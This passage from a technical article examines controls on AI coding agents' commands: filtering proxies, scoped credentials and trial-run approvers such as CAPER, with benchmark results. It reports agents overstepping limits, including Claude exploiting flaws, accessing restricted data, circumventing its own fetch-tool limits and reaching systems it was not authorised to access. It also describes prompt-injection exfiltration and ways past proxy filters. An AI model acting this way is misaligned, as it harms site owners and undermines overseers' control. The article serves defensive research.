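The tests in the running example would need such an exception. Most database drivers ignore the settings that direct traffic to Claude Code's proxy, so they can't connect from the sandbox even if the user has allowed the server. For a script like this, Anthropic suggests combining an exception with an ask rule, and tells the user to review the script at each prompt because Claude may have edited it. The user then has to read the tests before every run, which the sandbox was meant to make unnecessary.

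## Controlling outgoing network traffic while the command runs

An *egress control* limits where a program can send network traffic while it runs. If the tests behind `make test` try to contact a server, the control acts at that moment, whichever file the address came from. This covers network contact, which is one half of the definition of an external side effect. Changes that the contact causes at the other end are harder to control because they happen on somebody else's computer.

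### No network at all

The strictest egress control is to block all network access, which is the default in Codex's local sandbox. As long as the sandbox works as intended and the command can't pass requests to a service outside it, the false-negative rate for network contact is zero.

Data can still leave the machine through the agent itself. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code sends the user's prompts and the files Claude reads to the model's provider, with or without a sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which can contain the whole agent, blocks all network access by default, so the user has to allow the provider's address before the agent can work.

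Blocking outgoing traffic disrupts ordinary development. Package managers can't download libraries, Git can't exchange commits with a remote server, and tests that call an outside service fail. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a compromise for Codex's cloud environment, where the agent works on OpenAI's machines. Setup scripts first run with full internet access and install what the project needs. The agent then takes over, with internet access off by default.

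Splitting the task into phases works well when the developer can list the dependencies in advance. If the agent finds halfway through that it needs another library, it can't download the library until somebody changes the setup script or opens the network. Splitting also doesn't help with a test that needs a live service. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one developer's tests couldn't reach an outside service. Another user had turned internet access on and still couldn't connect. Someone replied that the program had to send its requests through a proxy.

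### How a filtering proxy handles a connection

A developer who needs some network access can allow particular hosts and block the rest. Claude Code's sandbox forces traffic through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that passes connections on. Suppose the user has allowed `github.com`, and the agent runs `git fetch` over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web protocol HTTP:

1. Claude Code starts the command with environment variables that give the proxy's address. Git reads them and connects to the proxy.
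2. Git asks the proxy for a connection to `github.com` on port 443.
3. The proxy compares that name with the user's allowed and denied domains.
4. The name is allowed, so the proxy looks up its numerical address and connects to it.
5. Git and GitHub's server set up encryption between themselves, and the proxy relays the encrypted data in both directions.

If the proxy refuses the host at step 3, Git receives an error and never contacts the server. A redirect to a different host requires a new connection, so the proxy checks that host too. The text rule for `curl` couldn't cover redirects.

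Programs that ignore the variables can't connect at all. Programs such as `ping` can't either, because they don't use TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic.

In manual mode, Claude Code holds a connection to an unlisted host and asks the user whether to allow it. This prompt is more informative than one for `make test`, because it shows a server that isn't in the command text. But answering "Yes" allows the host for the rest of the session, so a later command can contact it for a different purpose. Users who don't want to make these decisions can set a strict list, and the proxy refuses any host not on it.

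In auto mode with the sandbox on, Claude attaches to each command a list of the additional hosts it needs, and the classifier reviews the command and the list together. If the classifier approves, the proxy lets only that command reach those hosts, and only while it runs. The proxy blocks any host that neither the list nor the user's settings allow. The error message includes the blocked host, so Claude can add it to the list and propose the command again.

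This combines prediction with enforcement. If Claude guesses wrongly about which servers the tests will contact, the connection fails instead of going through unreviewed. But the command may already have done part of its work by then. If a script adds a row to a database and then contacts an unlisted host, running it again may add the row a second time.

### Who looks up the name

To connect to a named host, a program normally queries a name server for the host's numerical address. That query is itself a network contact, and it reveals to the name server which host the program is connecting to. In Claude Code's sandbox, a program that uses the proxy sends the proxy the host's name, and the proxy looks up the address only after checking that the domain list allows the host.

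The proxy then has to check the address that the lookup returns, because a domain's owner chooses that address and could choose one that refers to the user's own machine. Anthropic therefore has the proxy refuse an allowed name if it leads only to local addresses. These include the machine's own addresses and the one a cloud server uses to get information about itself, which can include credentials. Earlier versions of Claude Code connected to whatever address the lookup returned.

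The rule makes an exception for `localhost`, and allowed names on a company's internal network still work. But developers who give a local test server an invented name have to allow its IP address as well. If the user's traffic goes through a company proxy, Claude Code skips the check because the proxy does the lookup.

### What the proxy can read

Encryption hides most of a request from the proxy unless the proxy decrypts it.

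| Part of an HTTPS request | Without decryption | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Host name and port the program asks for | Readable | Readable |
| Amount and timing of the data | Readable | Readable |
| Path, such as `/company/app` | Hidden | Readable |
| Method, such as GET or POST | Hidden | Readable |
| Passwords, tokens and content | Hidden | Readable |

Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts outside the allowlist because the proxy relies on the host name the program supplies.

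A decrypting proxy sets up one encrypted connection with the program and another with the server, and reads the data as it passes between them. The program accepts this only if it trusts the proxy's certificate, so the sandbox must have that certificate installed. Some programs use their own list of trusted certificates and won't connect through the proxy. The proxy also handles every password and token in readable form, so a bug in it is more serious.

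Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic, but Anthropic built it to substitute credentials and says it doesn't filter content. Users who want to inspect content can run their own proxy. Claude Code's domain lists, prompts and local-address check don't apply to traffic sent to that proxy, so it has to replace those controls as well. A program can search outgoing data for a known password, but it has no similarly simple way to test whether a paragraph is confidential.

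### Reaching a host and changing something there

Every HTTP request begins with a *method*, a word for the kind of operation the client wants. GET retrieves a page or file, and HEAD retrieves the information about it that GET would return, without the content. POST submits data for the server to process, PUT stores something at the given address, and DELETE removes what is there.

RFC 9110, the current HTTP standard, calls a method *safe* if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so that a client using it does not request a change on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS (used to find out what a server supports) and the rarely used TRACE are safe. The distinction lets search engines follow links without deleting content.

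In the HTTP standard, "safe" describes what the client requests. The standard explicitly allows a server to do more, and nearly every server at least logs the request. Many websites also confirm an email address or cancel a subscription when somebody opens a link, which sends an ordinary GET request. The standard makes the site's owner responsible for keeping harmful actions out of such links, but a proxy can't check whether the owner has done so.

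In Codex's cloud environment, a user can limit HTTP requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. Most web pages and package downloads still work under this limit, but uploads to services that follow the HTTP standard are blocked. An attempted DELETE request is good evidence that the program is meant to change something, while a GET request is weaker evidence that it isn't.

It also blocks some requests that only read. Over HTTPS, Git uses POST to push, but it also uses POST to fetch from a modern server, because the request lists the commits Git wants and the ones it already has, and that list can be long.

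| Action | Host | Method of the main request | Path of the main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch from the company's repository | `github.com` | POST | `/company/app.git/git-upload-pack` |
| Push to the company's repository | `github.com` | POST | `/company/app.git/git-receive-pack` |
| Push to an unrelated repository | `github.com` | POST | `/someone/notes.git/git-receive-pack` |

The last part of each path names a program on the server, so "upload" means that the server sends data. A proxy that can read only the host has to treat all three requests alike, and the HTTP method wouldn't help distinguish them. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can separate them by path if its author has studied Git's protocol. It still can't determine from these requests whether a repository is public, and a classifier needs that information to judge a push by its destination.

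A rule that permits only safe methods, such as GET, also doesn't prevent data from leaving. A web search, for instance, usually puts the user's words in the address of a GET request, and any server can log the addresses it receives.

Anthropic uses a stricter rule for the web-fetching tool in its Claude chat service. Willison (2026) explains that the tool may open only exact addresses that the user has typed or the search tool has returned, so that the model can't compose an address containing private data. In July 2026 Willison reported that a researcher had found a gap in this protection. The rule would also be hard to apply to shell commands, because ordinary programs routinely compose addresses. A package manager, for example, builds one from the name and version of each library.

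### The controls in three products

Claude Code's local sandbox, Codex's cloud environment and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent all have domain lists. The Copilot agent works on GitHub's machines and submits its changes as a pull request.

| | Claude Code, local sandbox | Codex cloud | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for the agent's commands | No domains allowed, once the user turns the sandbox on | No internet after setup | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list |
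| What a rule can specify | Domains, numerical addresses and ports | Domains and HTTP methods | Domains, or web addresses with a path |
| Response to an unlisted host | The user or classifier decides, or the proxy refuses | Codex blocks the request | The firewall blocks the request and posts a warning |
| What the control leaves out | The agent's own web tools, hooks and MCP servers | Setup scripts | MCP servers and setup steps |

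The defaults reflect where each agent works. A local agent's user is often there to answer a prompt about a new host, but a cloud agent may run for an hour with nobody watching, so its maker must choose between no access and a prepared list. OpenAI offers a list of about 70 common domains for developers who turn access on. GitHub enables its recommended list by default so that the agent can download dependencies. That list covers package sources for operating systems and programming languages, container registries, certificate authorities, and hosts that supply browsers for testing.

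These prepared lists probably work well for most projects. In the benchmark by Davidovich and colleagues, a similar list combined with other limits reduced agents' performance only slightly, though many of the tasks didn't need the network. A project that depends on an unusual service will still fail until somebody adds that service to the list.

GitHub's warning appears in the pull request and shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so the developer learns which permission was missing.

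GitHub is also the only one of the three to document rules for part of a site. A user can allow `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` and everything below it without allowing `project-2` on the same host. A firewall has to decrypt HTTPS traffic to enforce such a rule, because the URL path is encrypted.

None of the makers presents its control as complete. GitHub says sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall, which "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution". OpenAI warns that turning on internet access exposes the environment to prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, malware and content with restrictive licences. It tells users to allow only the domains and methods they need and to review the work log. Anthropic says that any approach that allows outgoing traffic can leak data the agent can read.

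OpenAI gives the example of a bug report that contains hidden instructions. An agent that follows them sends the project's latest commit message to an attacker's server. Turning off internet access would block the request. So would allowing only hosts on the list of common dependencies, which doesn't include the attacker's server, or limiting HTTP methods, because the request is a POST. But the list and the method limit would both allow a GET request to a listed host with the same message in its URL.

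### Allowed hosts that accept anyone's uploads

A domain list works best when one trusted organisation controls everything on the host, as with a company's internal package server. It works less well for code-hosting sites, where anybody can open an account and store data. OpenAI's common list contains several of these sites, including `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and `bitbucket.org`, because projects download so much software from them.

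Allowing a host shared by many accounts permits traffic to all of them. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as `github.com` can create paths for data to leak. But developers can't easily leave these sites off the allowlist, because an agent that can't reach GitHub may be unable to fetch the project.

Path rules narrow the gap when an organisation keeps its repositories under one prefix. They become tedious when a project downloads libraries from dozens of unrelated accounts, because each new dependency may need another rule. A developer could instead copy the dependencies to an internal server and allow only that server, which makes the domain list useful again, but somebody has to keep the copies up to date.

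### Credentials that permit less

A proxy handles a request before it reaches the server, but the request's effect depends on the server. The server also checks the request's credentials. If the agent's access token permits only reading, the server rejects a deletion regardless of the method, path or program the agent uses. Narrow credentials can therefore limit changes that traffic rules can't detect.

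Claude Code on the web, which runs sessions on Anthropic's machines, applies this to Git. The user's real GitHub token stays outside the sandbox, and Git works through a special proxy:

1. Git sends its request to the proxy with a *scoped credential*, one that Anthropic made for this limited purpose.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and examines the Git operation. For a push, it checks, for instance, that the push goes only to the branch configured for the session.
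3. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

Anthropic designed this so that even compromised code in the sandbox can't take the user's Git credentials. The Git proxy can also distinguish a push to the session's branch from one that overwrites the main branch, because each push includes the name of the branch it will update. An ordinary domain list can't make this distinction, since both pushes are traffic to `github.com`.

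This arrangement would presumably have prevented two of the three overeager incidents from Anthropic's internal log. A proxy that allows pushes only to the session's branch would have blocked the deletion of the remote branches, and the agent would have had no GitHub token to upload.

A Git proxy can't prevent the third incident, the attempted change to a production database. Every other service would need its own proxy, written by someone who understands its protocol. For a database, it is simpler to give the agent an account that can read but not write.

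Claude Code's local sandbox has a more general feature called *masking*. The user marks a token as secret, and commands receive a placeholder instead. When a command sends a request to an allowed host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token. By default it does this for every allowed host, but the user can name the hosts that may receive the token. Masking requires the decryption setting because the placeholder is inside the encrypted request. Without that setting, the server receives the placeholder and rejects the request.

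Masking protects the secret but doesn't limit what it can be used to do. If the real token can delete a repository, a command that sends the placeholder to GitHub in a deletion request will delete the repository. A user who wants to prevent that also has to get a token with fewer permissions from GitHub.

Even a well-scoped credential does not restrict the content of the actions it permits. An agent allowed to push to only one branch can still push a commit containing a password, which anyone can read if the repository is public. Limits on the user's credentials also do not stop a program from sending data to someone else's account.

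### The October 2026 incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, accessed data that a site had restricted to paying users or users with a token, and got around limits in its own web-fetching tool.

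Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company found that the cases had minimal real-world impact and considered them much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

The four categories show the difference between contacting a site and having permission to act there, but they don't give a rate, and they include actions that didn't go through a shell. A domain list can't separate reading a public page from submitting a form on the same site. Limiting HTTP methods might have stopped some submissions, since websites usually send sensitive forms with POST, but it wouldn't by itself stop a program from retrieving restricted data with GET. Anthropic withheld details to protect the sites, so outsiders can't work out which cases a given rule would have caught.

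Anthropic went back to the strictest control by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This is easier in tests than in daily work, because testers can often substitute a simulated site, while an employee who asks Claude to look something up still needs the real one. Simulated sites may make the tests less realistic by leaving out things a model would meet on the real web.

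A network block also has to be configured correctly to work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests built by one outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected to the open internet.

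Finding the cases afterwards was laborious. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had overlooked, from runs that also turned out to have internet access. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now also runs a classifier that detects when a model unexpectedly obtains internet access or aggressively probes its test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An easier precaution is to try an outside connection from inside the sandbox before the agent starts. This check would probably have exposed the misconfiguration in the four security tests.

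## Running the command first in a disposable copy and judging what it did

In a *trial run*, a command gate runs the command in a disposable copy of the workspace, checks what changed, and then decides whether to keep the changes. This way, the gate doesn't have to predict the command's effects.

Mbox, a sandbox from MIT CSAIL that predates coding agents, let a program run as though it were changing the real files, then let the user choose which changes to keep. More recently, *hS* (2026) uses a similar technique to speed up shell scripts. It runs commands ahead of their turn, blocks network access, and keeps the file changes that don't conflict. A gate for an agent also has to judge whether the changes suit the task.

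In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present CAPER, a gate that uses a language model to judge what a command did in a trial run. Their example is `make clean && make`, which an agent might use to remove old build files and compile a project again. The makefile's `clean` entry deletes only the `build` directory in one workspace, but deletes the source code and the Git history in another. A gate that reads only the command gets the same input in both cases, while a trial run produces two very different lists of deleted files.

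Neither version contacts the network or changes anything outside the workspace. A perfect check for external side effects would therefore allow both.

### How CAPER handles a command

The agent works in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files, and the container has no network access. CAPER does the following for every shell command:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container.
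2. It runs the command, records the system calls, and holds back the output.
3. It reduces the record to a short *effects report*.
4. A language model, the approver, reads the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the report, and then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

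An allowed command runs only once, so the changes that are kept are the ones the approver judged. For local files, this closes the gap between time of check and time of use. CAPER also avoids the problem of undecidability because it reports on a single run.

The raw record of system calls is mostly noise, such as programs loading their libraries. CAPER's report keeps lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and reads of credentials. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. For output and network traffic, it also lists files that the same process had read beforehand, which suggests where the data came from but doesn't prove it. On one of the two benchmarks, the median raw record was 62.5 KB per command, and the median report was 0.9 KB.

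In one recorded case, the agent ran a project's own script for checking dependencies. The report showed that the script had read the project's `.env` file and then tried to reach outside servers. Nothing in the command's text pointed to either action. The approver blocked the command because this behavior went beyond a dependency check.

The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, and the snapshot and tracing added about half a second to an allowed command. CARE, which mostly uses fixed rules, takes a few milliseconds. But the same approver took 3.3 seconds without a report, so nearly all the delay comes from using a model as the judge.

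### Results on SABER

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains 716 tasks that each combine a legitimate request with a danger in the project. In 289 tasks, a file or a tool's output contains planted instructions. In 186, the agent can choose a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the other 241, something in the project, such as a README file, shows that the request would do harm there.

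Fixed rules check the agent's commands and the resulting state for harm. A language model can flag harms that the rules missed, but it can't overrule the rules' findings. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models without a separate gate. They found harm in 54.7% to 84.7% of runs, depending on the model, excluding runs in which the agent failed or refused unnecessarily. Tasks with warnings in the project had the highest rate of harm, 82.5%, so the models evidently made little use of the warnings.

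Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only a shell and counted those that received a verdict under every system. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash. Three of the rival systems are guardrail models, which are language models built to recognise unsafe requests or actions.

| System | Tasks ending in harm | Tasks completed safely | Commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | – |
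| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 11.6% |
| TS-Guard (guardrail model) | 18.8% | 44.7% | 22.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (guardrail model) | 18.6% | 53.1% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (guardrail model) | 16.0% | 52.1% | 10.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 10.1% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 23.7% |

CAPER's 95% interval runs from 5.0% to 9.1% and auto mode's from 12.2% to 18.0%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Strictness alone doesn't explain CAPER's result, because TS-Guard blocked almost the same share of commands but left nearly three times as much harm.

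However, CAPER blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks, and the agent safely completed fewer tasks than it did with no gate. Every SABER task contains a danger, so we can't infer from these figures how often CAPER would interrupt ordinary work.

The choice of agent affected the rate of harm more than any gate did. Without approval, an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, caused harm in 52.7% of its tasks, compared with 19.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

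SABER also has a category for outbound network traffic, which is its closest to external side effects. Harm occurred in 5.8% of these tasks with CAPER and 9.6% without approval. Those percentages fit 52 tasks, which would mean three harmful outcomes with CAPER and five without approval, far too few to establish that CAPER helps with network contact.

Wu and colleagues revised SABER's checks after finding mistakes, some of them familiar text-matching errors. For example, the original checks counted a search for the word `scp` as running `scp`, a program that copies files between machines. Researchers who correct a benchmark while testing their own system on it could unintentionally bias the result. CAPER's lead doesn't depend on the corrections, because under the original checks it scored 9.0% and auto mode, again the next best system, scored 16.0%.

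### Harm hidden inside a tool

For their second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, Wu and colleagues adapted 13 small projects from the tests for YoloFS, a file system for agents. In each of the 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool for an ordinary job, such as formatting code. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. The tool may be a script, a makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program.

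Each dangerous task has a *safe twin* with the same request, command and project files, but the twin's tool does only its job, so blocking it is always a mistake. A gate that reads only the request and the command can't distinguish the two tasks, as with the two copies of `npm run build`.

| System | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
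| No approval | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| CAPER | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

More harm occurred with TS-Guard than with no approval. TS-Guard blocked 38.9% of all commands but rarely blocked the harmful one, so it may have stopped the agent from inspecting the tools before running them.

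The last column counts a twin as blocked only if the gate blocked the command that runs the tool. CAPER blocked that command in one twin. But it blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks, and only 102 of the 204 were dangerous, so at least five twins had some command blocked.

This benchmark suits CAPER unusually well. All the hidden harm consists of deleted or overwritten files rather than network contact, so comparing the workspace before and after the run reveals it directly.

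### Why predicted effects didn't reduce false blocks

Wu and colleagues also used the twins to test whether a gate needs to run the command. They had a model read the command and the files it refers to, following references up to three levels deep, and predict the effects. They then gave the prediction to the same approver in place of the effects report.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
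|---|---|---|
| The conversation, including the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented harm at least as well as observing them did. The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks versus eight. Running the command first was useful because it let the approver allow harmless commands.

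Wu and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty. A prediction can raise enough suspicion for an approver to block a dangerous tool, but allowing a safe one requires some assurance that it does nothing else. A list of actual changes with nothing alarming on it gives much more assurance than a prediction does. The predicting model couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every twin that used one. But the approver also blocked 46.2% of the twins whose tool was a single readable script, so unreadable code doesn't fully explain why it blocked safe tools.

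With the effects report, the approver hardly needed the conversation. When it received only the command and the report, harm fell to 1.0% and it blocked no twins. This is a good result for the report, but it also shows that the benchmark barely tests consent. The hidden damage never falls on a file that the request names, so the approver can recognise it without knowing much about what the user wanted. Deleting the remote branch `old-login` is harder to judge, because the user may have asked for exactly that.

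The approver's ability matters too. With a weaker model as the approver, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

### Auto mode with another company's model

The auto mode figures, 14.8% and 62.7%, come from the official Claude Code program running other companies' models. GLM-5.3-Flash was the agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replaced the default classifier, Claude Sonnet 5. The figures therefore don't measure auto mode as Claude Code's users normally run it.

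In a more informative comparison, Wu and colleagues installed CAPER inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, with the same agent and judging model. With CAPER, 10.0% of SABER tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% with the built-in classifier. On the tasks with hidden harm, the rate was 6.9% with CAPER and 62.7% with the built-in classifier. The SABER result is worse than the 6.7% for CAPER by itself, perhaps because Claude Code has its own file-editing tools and CAPER checks only shell commands.

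In one task, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables. CAPER's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB but didn't identify the missing tables, so the approver had to interpret the change in size. It suspected data loss and blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

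### Leaving the undo to the agent

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a different approach to the same problem. The paper reviewed 290 reports of agents damaging or leaking files, 207 of which described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the reports gave the location, 42% involved harm outside the project, including leaked secrets. Most of the harm was therefore inside the project, where a check for external side effects wouldn't catch it. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent.

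The undo feature many developers already have doesn't help much with shell commands. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's rewind command restores files changed with its editing tools, but not files changed by Bash commands.

YoloFS keeps all of the agent's file changes separate from the real files. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent what changed, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user accepts or discards the remaining changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before a command reads a protected path.

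In the paper's own test, Claude Code ran 11 tasks with hidden damage and undid the damage by itself in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job. In one, a deployment script deleted the source directory after copying it, and Claude noticed but took the deletion for normal behaviour. The user could still have rejected the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone.

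In tests by Wu and colleagues, the agent was worse at noticing damage than at undoing it. It went back to an earlier state in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it never went back. Wu and colleagues conclude that a separate judge should decide whether to accept the changes before they take effect, because the agent that proposed a command is poorly placed to find fault with it.

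That conclusion seems right, but the comparison puts YoloFS at a disadvantage by leaving out the user's final review and the prompts for protected files. The 35.3% therefore includes harm that an agent would present to its user for review but that might never reach the real files. Nobody has measured how much of it users would catch. People approve most dangerous commands, but a list of deleted source files is much easier to judge than `make go`.

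Wu and colleagues also argue that YoloFS left more harm on SABER (21.2%) than running with no approval did (19.7%). This difference probably means nothing, because the 95% intervals overlap almost completely and the two sets of runs used different agent software.

### What a rollback can't restore

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a previous state exactly. Somebody must have recorded the whole state, the agent or user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A snapshot can meet the first two conditions for local files, but not the third once data has left the machine.

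A rollback can also destroy good work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a snapshot after a second person had edited it, they erased the later edits. Merging the versions preserved both people's work if they had changed separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed a decision. A developer who works in the same copy as the agent could lose work this way whenever a gate blocks a command.

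CAPER handles the problem of outsiders by turning off the network. The report still lists attempted connections, so the approver can judge them before any data leaves. But a program that can't connect may stop early. Suppose again that the tests in `git fetch; make test | tee log.txt` query a remote database and then save their timings in the user's home directory. Without a network, the query fails. If the tests stop there, they never write the timings file, so the report doesn't include that write.

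Wu and colleagues suggest sending traffic to a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder. That would let some programs continue, but a test that needs rows from a database may behave differently if it receives a placeholder instead.

Turning off the network also leaves a command's network operations undone even after the approver allows it. CAPER keeps the run it observed, and in that run `git fetch` failed. Somebody would have to run the command again with a connection, and the second run could differ from the one the approver judged. Wu and colleagues point out that a gate could admit selected hosts, such as package registries, because whatever they send back lands in the container and a rollback removes it. This works for downloads but not for `git push`, because the server would already have the commits by the time the approver decided.

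Another option is to hold external actions until a person or program has checked them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes local changes in a temporary copy and puts messages and other external actions in an outbox. It releases them only after checking the task as a whole, including which earlier results each message draws on. The system stopped the harmful action in time in all 45 risky workflows, while adapted versions of existing defences did so in 14. An outbox works well for a chat message, which is complete before it is sent, but less well for a test suite that needs the database's reply to one query before it can continue. After releasing an action, Cordon can record it or help compensate for it, but cannot undo it.

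### One run shows one behaviour

An effects report covers a single run, but a tool may act differently depending on the time, the machine or chance. This matters less for local changes, because CAPER keeps the changes from the run it tested and tests the command again the next time. Delayed effects are harder to judge because they happen after the run. If a command adds a line to a build script, the report shows the new line but not what it will do when a developer runs the build next week. CAPER's instructions tell the approver to consider delayed effects, but to do that it has to read the code and predict what will happen, which raises the same difficulties as for any other gate.

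Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about the trial run and adapts to it, and Wu and colleagues leave that test to future work. The 6.7% and 7.8% figures therefore apply to mistakes, faulty tools and planted instructions written without taking CAPER into account.
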